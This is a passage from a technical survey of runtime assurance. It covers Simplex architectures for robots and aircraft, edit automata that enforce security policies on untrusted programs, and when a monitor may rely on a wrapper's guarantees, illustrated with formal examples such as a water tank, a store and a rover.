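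They tested the architecture in two simulations. In the first, robots started on a circle with a radius of 10 and had to cross to the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 apart. With seven robots, at step 11 the baseline controller proposed paths that crossed, and the stored plan brought the group to safety. With twelve robots, the module rejected the proposed commands ten times, but all the robots still reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724. They also tested the seven-robot scenario with uncertain positions and velocities, where computing the reachable states took about 1.5 milliseconds, and with disturbances at each step, where it took about 2 milliseconds.

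The second simulation had F-16 aircraft flying towards each other across a circle. The baseline controller used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original system was designed for two aircraft at a time. With three, two of them came within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, kept the three at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but Black-Box Simplex made smaller course changes, so its minimum separation was 1,600 feet, compared with 5,342 feet for the original. With fifteen aircraft and 240 state variables, the original was again unsafe, while Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

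The simulations show that the module can safely combine two imperfect controllers when its model is accurate. Like the shield experiments, they don't test whether the model is accurate.

This variant gives a monitor a less explicit guarantee. The monitor may assume that the aircraft stay 1,500 feet apart and that a safe plan exists from every state they reach. But there is no formula for the set of states that have a safe plan, and the monitor has no access to the stored plan unless the module publishes it.

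### Contracts between components

A robot usually has several controllers, such as one that chooses destinations and one that steers. Wrapping each one separately may not protect the whole robot. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017) give each component a *contract*, which states what the component guarantees during the next period if its assumptions hold. Each component's decision module maintains its contract at runtime. If navigation guarantees *p* unconditionally, and planning guarantees *q* as long as *p* holds, the two together guarantee *q*.

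One example is a rover that must never run out of power. When the battery gets low, the planning component sends it back to the last charging station. Navigation guarantees that the trip back takes no more energy than the trip out. Suppose the rover left with 100 units, has used 49 and could use up to one more in the next period. It may continue for that period, because at worst it will then have 50 units left and need 50 to return, but after that it must turn back.

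Navigation can meet this energy guarantee only with its baseline controller. It can use its advanced controller while the rover is exploring, because the guarantee applies only to the return journey. When planning switches to its baseline controller and turns the rover back, navigation must switch to its own at the same moment. Phan and colleagues call this *coordinated switching*. A single decision module for the whole rover could also coordinate the switches, but it would need a recoverable region for every combination of controllers, and ten components would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

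The contracts give a monitor guarantees about individual components as well as the whole system. A navigation monitor can use the energy bound, and a battery monitor can use the proof that the battery never runs empty. The framework can also guarantee that the rover visits all its targets within a prescribed time, which is a safety property because it has a deadline.

### Recent designs

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes a delivery robot that uses reinforcement learning for its advanced controller and a well-understood geometric path follower for its baseline controller. The robot must stay within a metre of its path on a two-metre pavement. The decision module predicts the robot's state one period ahead, and returns control to the advanced controller only after the baseline controller has had time to stabilise the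 robot.

A single baseline controller can make *R* unnecessarily small. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) allow several in a later version, described in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Before deployment, they compute a recoverable region for each baseline controller and each range of path curvature. During the run, the module intersects each controller's regions for the curvatures ahead, and the advanced controller may act if at least one baseline controller could recover the robot. The exported guarantee is still the one-metre limit, together with membership in at least one of these intersections. The module took 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.13 at most, less than a tenth of the control period.

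In their simulation with exactly the modelled dynamics, looking one step ahead was enough. They then used a more realistic simulator, which included effects the model left out, to determine how far ahead the module has to look, and found a similar horizon on the physical robot. These tests are good engineering evidence, but the induction proves safety only for the modelled dynamics.

Synergistic Simplex lets the safety layer use some of the learned component's output under stated conditions. Designers usually forbid this because an error could spread to the verified part. Bansal and colleagues allow the safety layer to use the learned lane detector when checking for obstacles, for instance, because lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other.

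Other designs apply the pattern to larger learned systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes it as the runtime layer for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models. *GURU* (2026) uses it for a hierarchy of learned agents, with validated algorithms as the fallback and a rules engine as the decision module. The induction applies to *GURU* only if the rules guarantee that the fallback can still recover the system after each approved action.

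### Why the guarantee concerns states

Whether the braking guarantee allows an action depends on the vehicle's state. At 50 m and 10 m/s, the vehicle may accelerate, brake or alternate between the two, but at 10.5 m and the same speed it must brake. Whether a sequence of actions is possible therefore depends on the states it passes through, because the proof covers what the baseline controller can still do from a given state, regardless of how the system reached it.

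The guarantee therefore helps a monitor most if the monitored property is also about states. Suppose the property is that the vehicle never exceeds 5 m/s within 2 m of an obstacle. The guarantee limits the speed at 2 m to √(2 × 5 × 2) ≈ 4.5 m/s, and to less at shorter distances, so the property must hold. If the property is that the vehicle always signals before turning, the braking guarantee doesn't help.

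The limitation comes from the variables that designers usually include in the state. Phan and colleagues note in their work on components that any safety property can become a condition on states by adding variables that record the relevant history. A variable for whether the vehicle has signalled would make the signalling rule a condition on states, but the baseline controller and the decision module would then have to maintain that condition too.

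### Seeing which controller is in charge

The decision module always stores which controller is active. Neural Simplex uses a variable with one value for each controller, and the 2026 path tracker uses a mode flag and the number of the selected baseline controller. If the module publishes this signal, a monitor can use information that the exported guarantee doesn't contain.

Suppose a monitor can see the vehicle's speed but not its distance from the obstacle. At 10 m/s, it can infer from the guarantee only that the distance is at least 10 m. It can infer more if it also sees which controller is in charge. If the advanced controller is in charge at the start of a period, the check has just passed, so the distance is at least 11.41 m. If the baseline controller has just taken over, the distance is between 10 and 11.41 m. The monitor can use these tighter bounds only if its designer knows the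 switching rule and if nothing else, such as an operator's command, can cause a switch.

The signal also lets a monitor draw conclusions about the future. When the baseline controller takes over at 10 m/s in the traditional architecture, the vehicle will stop two seconds later. A monitor for "the vehicle stops within three seconds" can therefore report "true" immediately, whereas the state alone would leave the verdict unknown. In Neural Simplex this verdict may be premature, because control could return to the network before the vehicle has stopped. The baseline controller of the 2026 path tracker also gives up control, but only once the robot is back in a core region around the path, and calculations made before deployment give an upper bound on how long reaching that region can take.

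When several components coordinate their switching, the signal from one can also show which controller another is using. For example, if the rover's planning component has switched to its baseline controller, navigation has too. While an advanced controller is in charge, the signal gives no information about what that controller will do next beyond what the guarantee already implies. All these conclusions require the signal to match the controller whose commands actually reach the brakes.

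## What does an edit automaton guarantee about its output?

An edit automaton reads a program's actions one at a time, and passes, suppresses or inserts actions so that the resulting sequence satisfies a given property. It suits rules about the order of actions, such as "signal before turning", which the braking guarantee of a Simplex architecture doesn't cover. The idea comes from computer security, where the unverified component is untrusted code and the property is called a *policy*. A program can end at any moment, so a policy classifies both finite and infinite traces as valid or invalid.

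### Halting the program

The simplest enforcer halts the program just before it would break the policy. Schneider (2000) introduced automata for this kind of enforcement in *Enforceable Security Policies* and characterised the policies they can enforce. Such a *truncation automaton* has no information about what the program will do next, and must either let each action through at once or end the execution. Khoury and Hallé (2018) explain in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* that the policies enforceable under these conditions are exactly the safety properties.

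Suppose a program shops in an automated store. It can *browse*, *take* an item or *pay*, and each payment covers everything it has taken so far. If the policy is "take at most five items", a truncation automaton can halt the program when it tries to take a sixth.

Suppose the policy requires a program to pay for any goods it takes, but allows it to pay afterwards. In LTL this is □(take → ◇pay), which has the same form as the request property that no monitor can settle. A finite trace is valid if every take in it has been paid for by the end. A truncation automaton can't enforce this policy. If it lets the first take through, the program may never pay. If it halts the program instead, it also stops programs that were about to pay. The same is true of any policy that isn't a safety property, because some violations can't be detected from any finite prefix, so there is no right moment to halt.

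### Suppressing and inserting actions

In *More Enforceable Security Policies*, Bauer, Ligatti and Walker described automata that can do more than halt a program. A *suppression automaton* can drop an action and let the program continue, while an *insertion automaton* can add actions of its own. An *edit automaton* can do both, and the same researchers developed its theory in *Edit Automata*.

An edit automaton has a set of states, which may be infinite, a starting state and a transition function δ. Given the current state *q* and the program's next action *a*, the function returns a new state *q′* and either an action *b* to output or a dot, which means no output. If σ is the rest of the input, there are two kinds of step:

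(q, aσ) → (q′, aσ) with output b, if δ(q, a) = (q′, b)
(q, aσ) → (q′, σ) with no output, if δ(q, a) = (q′, ·)

When the automaton inserts an action *b*, the current action *a* remains next to be processed. When it suppresses *a*, it proceeds to the following action. To pass an action unchanged, the automaton inserts a copy and then suppresses the original. To replace an action, it inserts a different one and then suppresses the original.

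### Soundness and transparency

The literature requires two things of an enforcer. If *P* is the policy and E(σ) is the output for an input σ, they are:

- *Soundness*: E(σ) is in *P* for every input σ.
- *Transparency*: if σ is already in *P*, then E(σ) ≅ σ.

The symbol ≅ can mean that the two traces are identical, or only that they are equivalent in a sense the designer chooses. For the store, we might treat two traces as equivalent if they differ only in when the program browses.

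Earlier work suggests that an enforcer must be at least sound and transparent, according to *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018). Either property alone is trivial to achieve. An automaton that suppresses everything is sound as long as the empty trace is valid, and one that passes everything is transparent.

Even together, soundness and transparency put few limits on what an edit automaton does with an invalid input. Suppose the store also forbids the program to open the staff door. One automaton might drop that action and pass the rest, while another might output nothing from that point on. Both are sound and transparent. So a monitor's designer who knows only that an enforcer has these two properties can't predict how it will correct a violation.

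### Holding back an unpaid item

An edit automaton can enforce the payment policy by holding back each take until the payment arrives. In the following run, the program pays for its first item but ends without paying for its second.

| Step | Program's action | Output | Held back afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | browse | browse | nothing |
| 2 | take | nothing | take |
| 3 | browse | nothing | take, browse |
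| 4 | pay | take, browse, pay | nothing |
| 5 | take | nothing | take |
| 6 | browse | nothing | take, browse |

The input is "browse, take, browse, pay, take, browse" and the output is "browse, take, browse, pay". The program never receives the second item, because the automaton is still holding the second "take" when the program ends.

At step 2, the automaton suppresses the take but records it in its state. Let H(*w*) be the state in which it is holding the actions *w*, and R(*w*) the state in which it still has to release them. Step 2 is then δ(H(), take) = (H(take), ·), and step 4 consists of four transitions:

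δ(H(take, browse), pay) = (R(browse, pay), take)
δ(R(browse, pay), pay) = (R(pay), browse)
δ(R(pay), pay) = (R(), pay)
δ(R(), pay) = (H(), ·)

The first three output the held actions and the payment, and the last removes the original payment from the input.

The automaton also holds back the browse at step 3, although browsing is harmless. If it released the browse immediately, the output after step 4 would be "browse, browse, take, pay". The input up to that point is valid, so exact transparency requires the original order. Under the looser equivalence that ignores when the program browses, the automaton could release the browse immediately.

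Holding back an action works only if the program can continue as though the action had happened. In the store, the program must be able to keep browsing and eventually pay without having received the item.

### Infinite renewal

An edit automaton can enforce any *infinite renewal property*, which is a policy under which an infinite trace is valid exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are valid. The automaton holds back actions while the input so far is invalid and releases them whenever it becomes valid. If an infinite input is valid, infinitely many of its prefixes are valid, so the automaton eventually releases every action. If it is invalid, it has a last valid prefix, and the output stops there. The output is valid in both cases.

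This class includes every safety property that allows the empty trace, some liveness properties, such as the payment policy, and some that are neither safety nor liveness properties. The edit automaton can therefore enforce a property that no monitor can reach a verdict on. It doesn't have to predict whether the program will pay, because it withholds a take until the payment arrives.

The policy "from some point on, the program takes nothing more" is a liveness property outside the class that edit automata can enforce. Every finite trace satisfies it, so a transparent automaton has to output each take action as soon as the program attempts it. If the program keeps taking items forever, the output violates the policy.

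Khoury and Hallé describe another case, identified by Ligatti and colleagues. If only one valid continuation remains after some prefix, the automaton can stop reading the program's actions and output that continuation itself.

### The cost in memory and delay

If a program takes an item and then browses a million times before it pays, the automaton must store 1,000,001 actions. No fixed amount of memory is enough for every program, and there is no limit on how long the automaton may have to hold back a take.

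Beauquier, Cohen and Lanotte (2013) proved that edit automata with finitely many states can enforce only some of the *regular* properties, which are the properties of finite traces that an ordinary finite automaton can check. In *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021) state that the enforceable ones are those where every cycle in the checking automaton passes through a state that marks the trace as valid. Otherwise, a program could repeat a cycle any number of times while the trace remained invalid, and the enforcer would have to store every action.

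The payment policy is regular but fails this test. An automaton with two states, "settled" and "unpaid", can check it, but browsing in the unpaid state leads back to the same state. The store can solve this by allowing at most ten actions, including the first unpaid take, before the payment. The held actions are then a take followed by up to nine actions, each a browse or a take. That gives 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 possible sequences, which a finite automaton can store in its states. Beauquier and colleagues also give an algorithm that constructs the enforcer whenever a finite one exists. Deciding whether one exists takes time proportional to the square of the number of states in the checking automaton.

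### Why a controller can't wait

Bloem and colleagues consider halting, edit automata and buffering, and reject all three for circuits, which must produce an output at every step before what comes next is known. At the farm-road crossing, an enforcer can't delay a signal until it turns out to be harmless, because the lights must show something in the meantime.

The same applies to a moving vehicle. In the braking example, the vehicle needed 10 m to stop from 10 m/s. If an edit automaton held the brake command for one second, the vehicle would travel that distance before it started to brake.

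A shield avoids the delay, but it is not transparent in the sense used here, because it also blocks actions that would have turned out harmless, such as some openings of the water tank's valve. An enforcer that waited to find out whether the complete trace was valid would intervene too late, because the water would already be in the tank.

Edit automata can still protect a physical controller if it has some time to spare. Lanotte and colleagues use them for programmable logic controllers, the small computers that operate pumps and other industrial equipment. In each cycle, a controller reads its sensors, runs its code and sends commands to the equipment. The edit automaton runs on separate hardware between the controller and the plant, so it still works if malware infects the controller. It can suppress a wrong command and insert a correct one before the cycle ends. Lanotte and colleagues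 assume that each cycle takes less than half the time allowed, which leaves time for these corrections. To test the design, they infected the controllers for a simulated water-treatment plant with five different pieces of malware.

Their enforcers satisfy soundness and transparency, and two conditions that matter more for a controller than for a shopping program. The enforcer must not cause a deadlock, in which nothing more can happen, and it must not run forever without producing a visible action.

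### Actions outside the automaton's control

The result about infinite renewal assumes that an edit automaton can suppress and insert every action. Khoury and Hallé therefore treat it as an upper limit and distinguish four kinds of action:

| Kind | Can the enforcer block it? | Can the enforcer insert it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | yes | yes | opening a file |
| Suppressible | yes | no | decrypting a file |
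| Insertable | no | yes | a delay before processing a request |
| Observable | no | no | a tick of the clock |

An enforcer may be unable to decrypt a file on the program's behalf because it doesn't have the key. An enforcer that can block an action also can't necessarily hold it back until later. For example, it can stop a program from sending an email, but it can't pretend to have sent the email and wait for the reply before deciding whether to send it, because the recipient can't reply to an email that was never sent.

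An enforcer can therefore hold back part of a trace only if every action in that part is controllable. If the store can refuse a take but can't carry it out later, the enforcer can no longer enforce the payment policy with exact transparency. The store could instead require payment in advance, which is a safety property, but that rules out programs that take the item first and pay later.

Suppression can also have side effects on actions that the enforcer passes. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2018) shows that suppression alone can enforce every property in a safety fragment of an expressive logic, and gives an algorithm that generates the enforcer from a formula. In one of its hand-written examples, a server receives requests and sends answers. The enforcer hides all requests except those on one port, but the server still processes and answers the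 hidden ones, so an outside observer sees answers without preceding requests. A monitor that assumed every answer follows a request would be wrong, even if that was true of the server without the enforcer.

In their model, an enforcer also stops enforcing if it encounters an action that its rules don't cover, and from then on it passes everything. This is harmless in the example, where the uncovered action shuts the server down, but in general a designer has to check that the rules cover every action.

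### Combining enforcers

Connecting two edit automata in series does not always enforce both policies, even if each automaton is sound for its own policy. Suppose the store also lends trolleys, and a second policy says that a program must return any trolley it borrows. A second edit automaton enforces this by holding back each *borrow*, and everything after it, until the *return* arrives.

The program attempts the actions "take, borrow, pay" and then ends. The payment enforcer runs first and releases all three actions once it reads "pay". The trolley enforcer then outputs "take" but holds back "borrow" and "pay", because the program hasn't returned the trolley. The final output is "take", so the program gets the goods without paying, although both enforcers worked correctly.

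Reversing the order of the enforcers doesn't help. For the input "borrow, take, return", the trolley enforcer releases all three actions, but the payment enforcer then passes only the borrow and holds back the take and the return, so the program keeps the trolley.

A single automaton could hold everything back until the program has both paid and returned the trolley. This is sound, but consider a program that always borrows another trolley before it pays and takes another item before it returns the trolley:

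take, borrow, pay, take, return, borrow, pay, take, return, borrow, …

The program pays for every item and returns every trolley, so the infinite trace satisfies both policies. But after the first action the program always has an unpaid item or an unreturned trolley, so the automaton would hold back the entire trace. No edit automaton can be both sound and exactly transparent here, because if it released any part of the trace and the program then ended, the output would violate one of the policies. The two policies together are not an infinite renewal property, even though each is one on its own.

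Truncation automata for safety properties don't have this problem, because they only cut the trace short, and every prefix of a trace that satisfies a safety property also satisfies it. But a truncation automaton placed after the payment enforcer can break the payment policy by halting the output between the take and the payment. Without a further proof, only the policy of the last enforcer in a chain is certain to hold for the chain's final output.

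### What a monitor can assume

Soundness lets a monitor that reads the output assume that the trace lies in *P*. The input may violate *P* in any way, so a monitor that reads the program's own actions can't assume this. Soundness also guarantees nothing beyond the policy, which is why the server can seem to answer non-existent requests.

A designer who knows which automaton is in use can build stronger assumptions into the monitor. The payment enforcer, for example, always outputs a prefix of its input, and it releases a take only together with the payment for it. The designer can therefore assume that once a take appears, the payment is about to follow, whereas the policy alone would allow the payment to come a year later.

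The output may also end while the program is still running, for example when the program takes an item and then browses forever. Much monitoring theory, including the definition of an assumption used here, deals only with infinite traces. The assumption must therefore include traces in which nothing more happens, for instance by adding endless idle steps after the last output.

Soundness and transparency concern only the sequence of actions, not their timing. A monitor can therefore reach different verdicts on the input and the output even when the input is valid and the enforcer reproduces its sequence exactly. Suppose the program browses five seconds before noon, takes an item at noon and pays one minute later. In the output, the take and the payment both appear at 12:01. The property "the program pays within ten seconds of taking an item" is then false of the input and true of the output,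 while "the program takes an item within ten seconds of browsing" is true of the input and false of the output.

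## When may a monitor assume what a wrapper guarantees?

A monitor may assume what a wrapper guarantees if the trace it reads is one that the wrapper's proof covers. Shields, Simplex architectures and edit automata guarantee different things, but we can write all three guarantees in the same form. Let *E* be the set of traces in which the environment behaves as the environment model allows, and *G* the set of traces that satisfy the output guarantee. The wrapper's contract is:

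For every controller, if the trace is in E, it is also in G.

Here, a trace records what the environment does and what the wrapper outputs. For an edit automaton that controls every action, *E* can be the set of all traces, because soundness holds for every input.

### The rule and its proof

As long as the environment stays in *E*, the system can only produce traces that lie in both *E* and *G*. The monitor may therefore use any assumption *A* that contains all of these traces:

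E ∩ G ⊆ A.

To see that its verdicts are then correct, let *w* be the infinite trace the system is producing, and *u* the part the monitor has read. If the environment keeps to its model, *w* is in *E*. By the contract, *w* is also in *G*, and therefore in *A*. The verdict "true" means that every trace in *A* that begins with *u* satisfies the property, so *w* satisfies it. By the same argument, *w* violates the property if the verdict is "false". The verdict × can't occur, because it would mean that no trace in *A* begins with *u*, but *w* is such a trace.

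This argument uses Henzinger and Saraç's definition of when a finite trace settles a property under an assumption, and Cimatti and colleagues' definitions of the four verdicts. Neither paper discusses wrappers, so the short step from the contract to "*w* is in *A*" is an addition to their work.

*Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Finite- and Infinite-State Systems* (Tian, 2022) describes an earlier method by Leucker that also uses a model to monitor a system. The method requires every trace of the system to be a trace of the model, and its verdicts are undefined otherwise. It leaves the user to establish that this requirement holds, but for a wrapped controller, the contract shows that it does.

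### Assumptions that are too weak or too strong

The shield for the hot-water tank makes the valve keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Suppose a filter on the inflow pipe needs three seconds of continuous flow to flush, and a monitor reads the valve once per second to check the property "at some point the valve is open for three readings in a row".

Without an assumption, the verdict becomes true at the third open reading. If the monitor may assume that every new setting lasts three seconds, the verdict becomes true as soon as an open reading follows a closed one.

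A more cautious designer might assume only that every new setting lasts two seconds. This assumption also contains every trace the shielded tank can produce, so the verdicts remain correct. The only loss is the early verdict. After the first open reading, the valve could still close before the third under this assumption, so the monitor has to wait for the third reading.

Another designer might also assume that the valve opens within the first minute, because it did so in every test. Under this assumption, the verdict is true before the monitor has read any input. But if nobody draws water, the agent may leave the valve closed indefinitely, and the shield does not intervene. The filter is then never flushed, and the verdict is wrong.

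Cimatti and colleagues observe that strengthening an assumption never makes a monitor less conclusive. "Unknown" may change to "true" or "false", and any verdict may change to ×, but the reverse changes never occur. This makes it tempting to add assumptions, but it also means that the number of conclusive verdicts is no evidence that an assumption is justified.

### Computing the verdict

The rule refers to infinitely many infinite traces, which no monitor can check one by one. Cimatti and colleagues give an algorithm that works with finite sets of states instead. It adds the assumption to the construction that uses two Büchi automata, one for the property and one for its negation.

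The assumption is a finite transition system *K*. The algorithm combines *K* with the automaton for the property so that the two advance together. The accepting runs of this combination are the traces of *K* that satisfy the property. The algorithm also combines *K* with the automaton for the negated property, which gives the traces of *K* that violate the property. It then removes from each combination the states from which no accepting infinite run can continue.

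During monitoring, the algorithm keeps two sets called *belief states*, one for each combination, containing the states that combination could currently be in. At every new observation, the algorithm replaces each set with the possible successors of its members that are consistent with the observation. If the monitor sees only part of the system's state, it can rule out fewer successors, so the sets stay larger.

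As in the construction without an assumption, the verdict is unknown while neither set is empty, true if only the set for the negation is empty, and false if only the set for the property is empty. If both sets are empty, no trace that *K* allows fits the observations, and the verdict is ×.

For the valve, *K* needs only six states. The valve is open or closed, and in either case it must keep its setting for two more readings, one more, or none. The table shows a run that starts with the valve closed and free to change.

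| Reading | Possible state of K | Can the property still be satisfied? | Can it still be violated? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed | closed, free to change | yes | yes | unknown |
| open | open for at least two more readings | yes | no | true |
| closed | none | no | no | × |

The second row contains the early verdict. A run violates the property only if the valve is never open for three readings in a row. The valve has already been open for one reading, and *K* requires it to stay open for two more. No infinite run that violates the property can continue from this combination of states, so the algorithm has already removed it, and the set for the negation is empty. The third row can't occur as long as the contract holds and the monitor reads the trace that the contract describes.

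The algorithm doesn't store the trace, and its time per observation depends on the sizes of *K* and the property, not on how long the system has been running. Cimatti and colleagues prove it correct by induction over the observations. After each one, the two sets contain exactly the states a fitting run could have reached.

### Inserting the shield

Constructing a shield already produces most of *K*. We take the states in the game's winning region. For each state, we keep the permitted actions and every response to them that the environment model allows. The traces of this transition system include everything the shielded tank can do while the model holds, whichever permitted actions the agent chooses.

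We must also remove the state that represents a departure from the environment model, because the shield permits everything in that state. If we left it in, the verdicts would still be correct, but *K* would allow the environment to depart from its model at any moment. The valve could then close early after the first open reading, so the verdict would stay unknown.

A *K* built from the whole game tracks the water level, which the six-state version leaves out. A monitor that reads only the valve doesn't need the level, because the environment model allows the inflow and outflow to cancel. The level can then stay at 50 litres forever, so the shielded tank can produce every sequence of valve settings that respects the three-second rule. A monitor for a property about the water level would need the larger version. Such reductions are worth looking for because, as Tian shows, monitoring under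 an assumption is in general as hard as model checking.

For an edit automaton, *K* can be an automaton that checks the policy. For a Simplex architecture, it can be the single constraint that every state lies in the recoverable region *R*. But distances and speeds are real numbers, and a finite transition system can't represent them exactly. Tian extends the method to such variables using solvers that work with numbers directly.

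Tian points out that monitoring a property under an assumption isn't equivalent to giving an ordinary monitor the new property "if the assumption holds, then the original property holds". For example, the original property might be "the valve is never open for three readings in a row". When the valve opens, the verdict under the assumption is "false", because the assumption requires the valve to stay open. The ordinary monitor reports "unknown", because the valve might still break the assumption by closing after one second, and any trace that breaks the assumption satisfies the new property. Using the new property preserves the verdict "true" but can change "false" to "unknown". It also changes × to "true", since a trace that has already broken the assumption satisfies the new property whatever happens next.

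### Is it the same trace?

The proof of the rule assumes that the monitor reads the trace that the contract describes. A real installation can violate this assumption in several ways.

The wrapper lacks *complete mediation* if some relevant actions can bypass it. For example, if the valve has a hand lever, a technician can bypass the shield and open the valve for a second. The monitor reads "closed" and then "open", and wrongly reports that the filter will be flushed. At the next reading the valve is closed again and the verdict changes to ×, but someone may already have acted on the first verdict.

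The monitor may also read at a different point from the one the contract covers. If the level is 95 litres and the agent tries to open the valve, a post-posed shield keeps the valve closed. A monitor on the agent's side of the shield reads "open" and reports "true", although no water has flowed.

Even at the right point, the same word can refer to different events. For the shield, "open" means that it is sending the command to open, but a monitor might use a switch that reports "open" only when the valve is fully open. If the valve takes a second to open fully, the switch may report "open" for only two of the three guaranteed seconds, and a monitor that applies the three-second rule to the switch will reach the wrong verdict.

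### What the monitor can see

Often the monitor can't read the events in the contract, only some function *h* of them, called the *observation map*. If the monitor has read *o*, its verdict must account for every trace *w* in *A* for which *h*(*w*) begins with *o*.

The translation can go wrong even when the guarantee is simple. Suppose the shield keeps the tank's level at 99 litres or below, and the monitor reads a gauge that rounds to the nearest 5 litres. A level of 98 litres then appears as 100. If the designer copies the guarantee as "the reading is never above 99", the monitor gives the verdict × although nothing is wrong. The correct translation allows readings up to 100.

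Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, found a similar problem in software. They start from a component verified to satisfy a guarantee if its environment satisfies an assumption, and add a monitor that raises an alarm if the environment violates that assumption. Their example is a program that calculates the length of a journey from GPS data. Each line of the input should contain a time, a latitude and a longitude. The monitor runs inside the program and observes only the values the program gets from an input library.

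They compare two versions of the program. One reads the numbers one at a time with a library function that silently skips line breaks, while the other reads a line at a time and takes its first three numbers. If the input loses its line breaks, the first version still works, but the second treats the whole journey as one line, reads a single point and calculates a wrong distance. The monitor does not detect the error. If instead an upgraded sensor adds the altitude to every line, the second version ignores it, but the first reads it as the next time value. The monitor is then likely to raise an alarm because the numbers no longer make sense.

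Before deployment, Sokolsky and colleagues therefore model what the library does to the input. They then check that the monitor accepts every input that satisfies the contract's assumption. For a wrapper, the analogous check is that the monitor's assumption contains the observations from every trace in *E* ∩ *G*. This check ensures that a trace within the contract never leads to ×. Some violations can still go unnoticed, as the missing line breaks did.

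### Steps and starting points

LTL measures time in steps, and the wrapper and the monitor may use different steps. Under the shield's rule, a new setting lasts three steps of one second each. If a monitor reads the valve every two seconds and applies the same formula to its own readings, it will assume that the valve stays open for at least four seconds, from the first reading to the third, although the shield guarantees only three. If it reads the valve twice per second, it will assume less than the shield guarantees, so it will miss early verdicts, but the verdicts it does reach will be correct.

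When a wrapper guarantees an upper limit, such as "an acknowledgement follows within ten steps", a monitor that steps faster than the wrapper will assume too short a deadline. If the monitor steps twice a second and the wrapper once, the monitor would expect the acknowledgement within five seconds, although the wrapper allows ten. Tian assumes that the system and the monitor are synchronised, typically with a fixed sampling rate, and the thesis does not cover systems that report events at irregular times.

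The guarantee must also hold from the monitor's first observation. If the agent controls the valve directly for a few seconds while the shield starts up, it may open the valve for only one second. A monitor that is already running will then report "true" too early.

A monitor that starts late can also give a wrong verdict. Suppose it crashes and restarts when the valve has been open for two seconds, and it must now check whether the valve will stay open for the next three seconds. If the monitor starts in the state "the valve has just opened", it reports "true", but the valve may close a second later. The monitor should start with every state that the shielded tank could be in at that moment.

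The resets that Cimatti and colleagues describe avoid this problem when the monitor hasn't crashed. At a reset, the algorithm merges its two belief states into one set of all the states *K* could be in, given the monitor's observations. It advances this set by one step and then splits it again according to whether the property or its negation is to hold from that point on. The monitor therefore keeps the information about how long the valve has been open.

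### When the wrapper depends on the monitor

A designer might also want the monitor to check whether the environment stays in *E*, as the wrapper's proof requires. But if the monitor uses *G* for this check, the monitor and the wrapper depend on each other.

A wrapper might let a warehouse robot drive fast only when the monitor reports that the aisle is clear. The monitor measures the robot's speed but can't detect whether the aisle is clear. Its designer knows the wrapper guarantees that the robot drives fast only in a clear aisle, and so designs the monitor to report a clear aisle whenever the robot drives fast. Because of this report, the wrapper lets the robot keep driving fast even if a person steps into the aisle.

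In this system, the monitor's report is correct if and only if the wrapper keeps its guarantee. This doesn't show that either component is right, because it would also be true if the report were wrong and the wrapper broke its guarantee.

A circle of this kind can be sound if each component relies only on what the other has already done. For example, a wrapper might limit a robot to 1 m per step in the aisles and 3 m elsewhere. The monitor has no position sensor, so it reports a range of positions that the robot could have reached. It calculates each range from the previous one, assuming that the robot has obeyed the limits. The wrapper uses the latest range and applies the lower limit if any part of it lies in an aisle.

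The monitor again relies on the wrapper and the wrapper on the monitor, but now we can prove both right by induction over time:

- At the start the robot stands at its dock, so the first report is correct.
- If the report after step *n* is correct, the wrapper applies a limit in step *n* + 1 that is low enough for the robot's true position. The robot therefore obeys the limits, and the report after step *n* + 1 is correct too.

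The range grows as the robot moves, so the robot will eventually have to drive slowly everywhere, but it won't break the limit in an aisle.

In the unsound circle, the report and the guarantee depend on each other at the same moment, so an induction has no earlier fact to start from. A delay alone wouldn't fix this, because an aisle that was clear one step ago may not be clear now. The induction also needs a proof that correctness carries over from one step to the next.

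Induction doesn't justify circular reasoning about liveness properties either. Suppose the wrapper guarantees that it eventually releases a command if the monitor eventually gives clearance, and the monitor guarantees that it eventually gives clearance if the wrapper eventually releases the command. Both could wait forever without violating either guarantee. Since no violation occurs at any step, a step-by-step proof can't exclude this outcome. Guarantees that depend on each other in this way should therefore be safety properties, with a deadline if necessary.

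### Verified annotations in Lola

Lola is a language for writing monitors that calculate output streams from streams of input values, such as altitude and speed. *Monitoring with Verified Guarantees*, by Dauer, Finkbeiner and Schirmer, adds two kinds of annotation to Lola. An `assume` annotation states a condition on the inputs, and an `assert` annotation states what must then be true of the outputs. A solver tries to prove the assertions before the monitor runs. A longer article with the same title, by Baumeister, Dauer and colleagues, adds a proof that the method is sound and a way to check the assumptions at runtime.

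One of their examples is a monitor for an unmanned aircraft that can trigger three emergency manoeuvres: braking during take-off, releasing a parachute if the aircraft leaves its permitted area, and aborting a landing to climb. The assertion is that the monitor never triggers two at once. Braking requires an altitude below 1 m, the parachute more than 100 m, and an aborted landing at least 10 m, so braking can't coincide with either of the others. But at 150 m, the conditions for the parachute and the aborted landing could both be met. The solver can exclude this only under the assumption that the aircraft never tries to land outside its permitted area.

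When an output depends on earlier values, the proof uses induction over time. The solver first checks the assertion at the beginning of the stream. It then checks it at an arbitrary position, assuming it was true at the preceding ones. Lola also allows references to future values, so the solver checks the end of the stream separately.

The method never accepts a false assertion, but it rejects some true ones. Baumeister and colleagues give the example of a stream that starts at 0. At each step it is reset to 0 if its previous value was at most 10, and otherwise increases by an input of at most 10. The stream is always 0, but the solver rejects the assertion that it never exceeds 100, because the induction step assumes only that the previous value was at most 100. That value could be 95, and adding 10 would give 105. A designer whose wrapper and monitor rely on each other's guarantees can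 run into the same difficulty, and may have to prove a stronger statement than the one of interest.

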